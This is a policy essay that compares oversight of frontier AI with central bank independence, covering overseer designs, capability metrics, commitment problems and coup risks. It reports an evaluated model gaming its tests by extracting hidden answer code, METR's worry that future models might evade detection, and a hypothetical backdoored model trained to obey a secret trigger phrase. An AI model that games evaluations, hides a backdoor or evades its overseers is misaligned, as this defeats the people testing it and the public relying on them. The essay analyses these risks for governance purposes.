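Congress could also create an overseer within the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office for AI could employ its own experts and read the unredacted risk reports that companies now show only to evaluators they choose.

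However, it could not order a company to do anything. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so another body would have to impose fines and bans. Its budget would also depend on Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funds. Even so, this is the most promising way to combine public authority with independence from the president, as long as legislators accept that the overseer would investigate and not regulate. The proposals before the new Congress are more modest. Some Democrats have suggested a select or joint committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

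Wallsten would seek independence through private money. He proposes a research institute with about 14 scholars and a $12 million annual budget, paid for by an endowment that the donors could not take back. At 4% annual spending, the endowment would need to be $300 million. His model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. The institute would study whether companies' safety policies actually constrain them, without access to their models. It would be very hard to pressure, though partly because it would have no power that anyone needed to influence.

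An international body would also be outside any one president's control. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate. The financial board cannot bind its members, and an AI version would also depend on national regulators to act on its advice. Google proposes a system in which each country tests its own developers' models and recognises the others' approvals. This system would be only as reliable as its weakest national tester, because the other countries would have agreed to accept that tester's approvals.

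### Overseers inside the companies

Companies can create independent overseers without waiting for governments. Caputo (2024) uses the Fed as one of his examples in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, published by the legal website Lawfare. He points out that OpenAI's chief executive controlled who sat on its Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and decided what to pass on to management and the board. Members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive but got its information from people he had chosen.

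Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to such teams, protect members from removal, and fund their work with money set aside that does not depend on the company's growth. These protections closely copy the Fed's own. They would make it safer for an employee to report that a profitable model is dangerous.

OpenAI's 2023 crisis is a hard test for the idea of independent oversight. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had clear legal authority to do this. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days Altman had returned and most of the directors had left the board.

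An independent safety team might have helped the board by giving it specific evidence to show the staff, but it would not have changed what employees and investors stood to lose. The team's protections would also have depended on company rules that the next board could rewrite, much as Rogoff's critics said a government could strip a central bank of its independence. Protection from dismissal also does not stop people from resigning, and by October 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, according to Caputo.

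When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and a safety committee kept the power to halt a release. However, employees could still walk out if they opposed how either power was used.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more carefully designed. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, choose their own successors and gain over time the right to appoint a majority of its directors. But they serve only one-year terms, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. The trust also operates at the board level, and Caputo thinks independent oversight there is ineffective by itself because directors need someone inside the company who can safely bring them bad news.

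Anthropic's trust has not faced a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so its strength is uncertain. It has not insulated the company from competition. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure as one reason. Trustees who agreed with the commitment could still have thought it pointless to keep while rivals went ahead.

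Rules that apply to every developer would reduce that pressure, and Thomas's plan includes one that would also strengthen internal overseers. Each company would appoint safety officers, who could need a licence from the watchdog to sign off on tests. Officers from different companies would form a committee that could contact the watchdog's board directly. An officer who refused to approve a model might still lose the job, but would keep a licence that other developers needed. The company would then have to find another licensed officer willing to sign.

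## Where the comparison with central banks fails

The argument for overseeing AI in the way that democracies control money runs roughly as follows:

1. Control over frontier AI is a lever, as control over interest rates is.
2. Whoever controls it will be tempted to misuse it.
3. A body that is insulated from politics and answerable for a clear mandate can resist the temptation.
4. Democracies should therefore give such a body power over frontier AI.

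It is not yet clear that any frontier AI developer has the kind of influence over the economy that a central bank has through interest rates. Nobody can opt out of the official interest rate, but a firm that dislikes one developer's model can buy another's. That would change if one developer pulled far ahead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

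If a developer worked at double speed for a year while a rival stayed at the old pace, it would gain a lead worth a year of the rival's work. If the rival also sped up, to 1.7 times the old pace, the lead would be worth less than four months. So AI could become a lever quickly only if the acceleration stays inside one or two companies.

### A settled goal

Tucker would insulate an agency from politics only if the public has settled on a goal for it. Most people would agree that AI should not help anyone spread a disease or overthrow a government. They agree much less about jobs, privacy, military use and how fast the technology should advance. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. But an unelected body that also ruled on jobs and inequality would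 be making much of a country's economic policy.

A legislature could avoid this by limiting the overseer to catastrophic risks, as Thomas would. Even then, someone has to decide how much benefit to give up for greater safety. Suppose that delaying a model costs the public $1 billion a month, and that more testing would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a delay of up to ten months is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million, which justifies a delay of up to about three days.

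Congress could set the chance of disaster it would tolerate. Tucker suggests something similar for financial crises, according to Money and Banking. But nobody could tell whether the overseer was meeting the target. The chance of getting through a decade without a disaster is 99.9% if the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, and still 90% if it is 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be little evidence that the overseer had met the target.

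### A number like inflation

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

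| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. A central bank would face the same spread if one method put inflation at 2% and another put it at 48%.

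METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than METR's trend implies.

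Measures of AI capability also lack steps of equal size, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature therefore couldn't sensibly tell an overseer to hold the growth of AI capabilities to a set percentage a year.

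Mehta answers part of this well by pointing out that banks' risk-weighted assets are also estimates, and regulators have found them useful. Setting a threshold also does not require a scale with equal steps. A roughly correct ranking of models is enough, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks provide one. An overseer could therefore require stronger safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level.

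The main purpose of an inflation target is to help the public judge the central bank. A time horizon does not do this for an AI overseer, since it only helps the overseer judge the models. Inflation is also the harm that a central bank has to prevent, whereas a time horizon measures a model's skill, which can increase while the danger falls if the model's safeguards improve faster.

### Whose promises need protecting

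Tucker also requires a commitment problem. In AI, both developers and governments have trouble keeping their promises.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. Developers also decide for themselves what those commitments mean. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Competition makes restraint harder, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* predicts that the pressure on developers and nations will grow as AI speeds up AI research.

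This differs from the central banker's problem, as an example with invented payoffs shows. The table gives what one developer gains.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 10 | 1 |
| It rushes | 12 | 4 |

The developer gains more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each if neither had rushed. A safety officer whom the chief executive could not dismiss might hold one company to its promise not to rush, but that company would then get 1 and its rival 12. In Barro and Gordon's model, a country that binds itself to low inflation is better off even if its neighbours keep inflating. A developer, however, needs a rule that also binds its rivals, and so does a country whose foreign competitors will not slow down.

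The commitment problem for governments is closer to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. A government may sincerely announce that it will block any model that fails a safety test. But by the time one fails, the developer has spent heavily on training it, investors and customers are counting on it, and blocking it might give a rival country the lead. The government will be tempted to allow its release. Developers can predict this, so they have less reason to make sure their models pass. An overseer that did not have to worry about the next election could more easily block the model as announced. This is the strongest case for insulating an AI overseer, and it applies even when politicians are honest and competent.

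AI fits Tucker's remaining conditions less well. He wants a community of experts outside the agency who can check its work. Many academic economists study interest rates, but developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Tucker also wants officials to care about their reputations, which he argues in The Regulatory Review can bind them to their mandate. A central banker gets credit for bringing down inflation, but an AI overseer who prevents a disaster may have no visible result to point to. The overseer could probably also earn far more working for a developer.

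Finally, Tucker would not let an independent agency make choices that "materially shift the distribution of political power", and deciding who may use the most capable AI systems could be such a choice.

### A lever in private hands

The Fed can raise interest rates without anyone's cooperation, whereas an AI overseer can only give a developer orders and then try to find out whether it complied.

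A central bank, like an AI overseer, works through private firms, but commercial banks depend on reserves that only the central bank can issue. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, because nobody can train a large model without it, but private companies in many countries sell it. A government could take over the developers or their data centres, but it would then hold the concentrated power that many people want an overseer to prevent.

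AI also has no single issuer. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Thomas would let American cloud companies offer foreign or open models only if the models met domestic requirements, and businesses that used an open model would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. He expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals. Someone planning an attack can run a copy at home without attesting to anything. Thomas admits that no scheme can fully solve the problem.

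Banking also crosses borders, so regulators agree on minimum standards that each country enforces. This is a reasonable model for AI, but poor enforcement in one country is a bigger problem for AI than for banking. A badly supervised bank can cause trouble abroad, but its losses usually fall first on its own shareholders and creditors, whereas a dangerous AI model published in one country is available in every country the same day.

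Mistakes are also easier to correct in monetary policy than in AI oversight. A committee that raises rates too far in March can cut them in May. The cut won't restore every lost job, and the errors of the 1970s took many years to put right, but officials can usually change course once they see the figures. Withdrawing an AI model does not undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

An AI overseer should therefore act on weaker evidence than a central bank would need, so it will more often restrict safe models. Restrictions that expire after, say, 90 days unless the overseer renews them would limit the resulting delays. Most delays do little lasting harm unless a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime.

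### Interest rates cannot seize a state

As Federal Reserve chair, Arthur Burns may have helped Richard Nixon win an election, but he could not have used monetary policy to help Nixon cancel an election. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI might let a very small group take over a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

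Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. Leaders of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them, secretly make systems that other people use loyal to them, or keep for themselves the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

The argument assumes that AI can replace people throughout armies and ministries, and that governments will let it. Even then, opponents might have capable AI of their own. But rules against such uses are easier to pass before anyone in power depends on AI.

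An overseer with full access to every AI developer would be worth capturing. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Once captured, the overseer could approve one group's system and hold back everyone else's, whereas a captured bank supervisor overlooks bad loans.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that different organisations write the safety specifications, maintain the testing tools and evaluate the models. Suppose a plot needs control of all three, and the plotters have a 10% chance of controlling each. If those chances are independent, they have a 0.1% chance of controlling all three. If one president appoints the heads of all three, the figure is much closer to 10%. Splitting the work also gives spies more places to look. If they have an independent 10% chance of penetrating each organisation, they have a 27% chance of penetrating at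 least one. So it makes sense to divide the power to decide, but to keep the most sensitive information in as few places as possible.

Tucker's constitutional argument applies to AI better than his tests do. In *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap*, he bases the independence of monetary policy on constitutional values as well as on its results. One could similarly argue that nobody should have sole control of AI powerful enough to let them govern without other people's cooperation, even though AI has no equivalent of an inflation target. But this argument supports dividing control among several institutions, and gives little support to concentrating it in one insulated body.

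### A president's order

Suppose Congress requires an overseer to approve AI systems before federal agencies use them. The president wants a system that chooses which tax returns to audit. Evaluators find that it singles out donors to the other party, and the president tells the overseer to approve it by Friday.

If one official runs the overseer and the president can dismiss that official at will, the president can overcome a refusal by appointing a more obedient replacement. A commission of seven members with long, staggered terms and protection from dismissal without cause could keep refusing for years. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes such a commission, with 14-year terms and its own source of funds. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, a president could probably dismiss all seven members at once.

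Congress might try to make only the AI overseers' testing work independent and leave decisions about use to the president. Tarullo (2025), a former Fed governor, thinks a similar division between the Fed's monetary policy and its bank regulation is unworkable because the same officials do both jobs.

A public override is more promising, because it does not restrict dismissals. The law could let the president overrule the overseer only through a written order, which would go to Congress with the test results. Britain lets an order to the Bank of England stand for 28 days without Parliament's approval. A month of politically motivated audits before an election could do much more damage than a month of badly chosen interest rates, so an order on AI should take effect only once Congress has approved it, perhaps with an exception for urgent defence against an attack.

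The president could fairly object that voters elected the president, not the overseer. The overseer should therefore decide only whether the system passed its tests and complies with the law, and leave the merits of the audit policy to politicians.

A larger gap in these protections is that a president, who can't set the Fed's interest rate without the Fed, could tell the tax agency to install the system without approval. Stopping that would depend on officials refusing, on the courts, and on the AI itself. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also recommend building systems that will not help with a coup, a safeguard with no counterpart in central banking.

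### A hidden loyalty

Suppose a developer's chief executive and two engineers secretly train a model to serve them whenever it receives a certain phrase. It otherwise behaves well. The company sells it to government ministries and uses it to help train the next model, which may inherit the loyalty.

Protecting the overseer from politicians does not help, because nobody has given it an order. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. If one prompt in a million set off the behaviour, 100,000 random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If the trigger were a long secret phrase, random tests would almost never include it.

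METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that seemed to behave much better, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. It said that checking for this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Checking for a loyalty that someone deliberately built into a model requires the same access.

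The resident bank examiner is the most useful idea to borrow here. Examiners would need to see the training data, the changes to the code and the names of those who approved them, in records that the chief executive could not alter. Legal penalties for deceiving examiners would give the two engineers a reason to confess. METR lacked that kind of authority when it tested Sol. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

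The protected safety teams Caputo proposes could take an employee's warning to the company's board, but if the chief executive dominates the board, employees need a way to reach someone outside the company. Rotating examiners between companies would make them harder to bribe, which matters because a corrupt examiner would be worth far more to these plotters than to a bank.

Examiners need access to almost everything to find a hidden loyalty in a model, but a president who can command the overseer could exploit that access. One compromise is to let examiners inspect everything on the company's premises without copying the model's weights, and to have them report to Congress as well as the executive. A different body would handle approval. Bank supervision works without these precautions because knowing everything about a bank does not help anyone take over the country.
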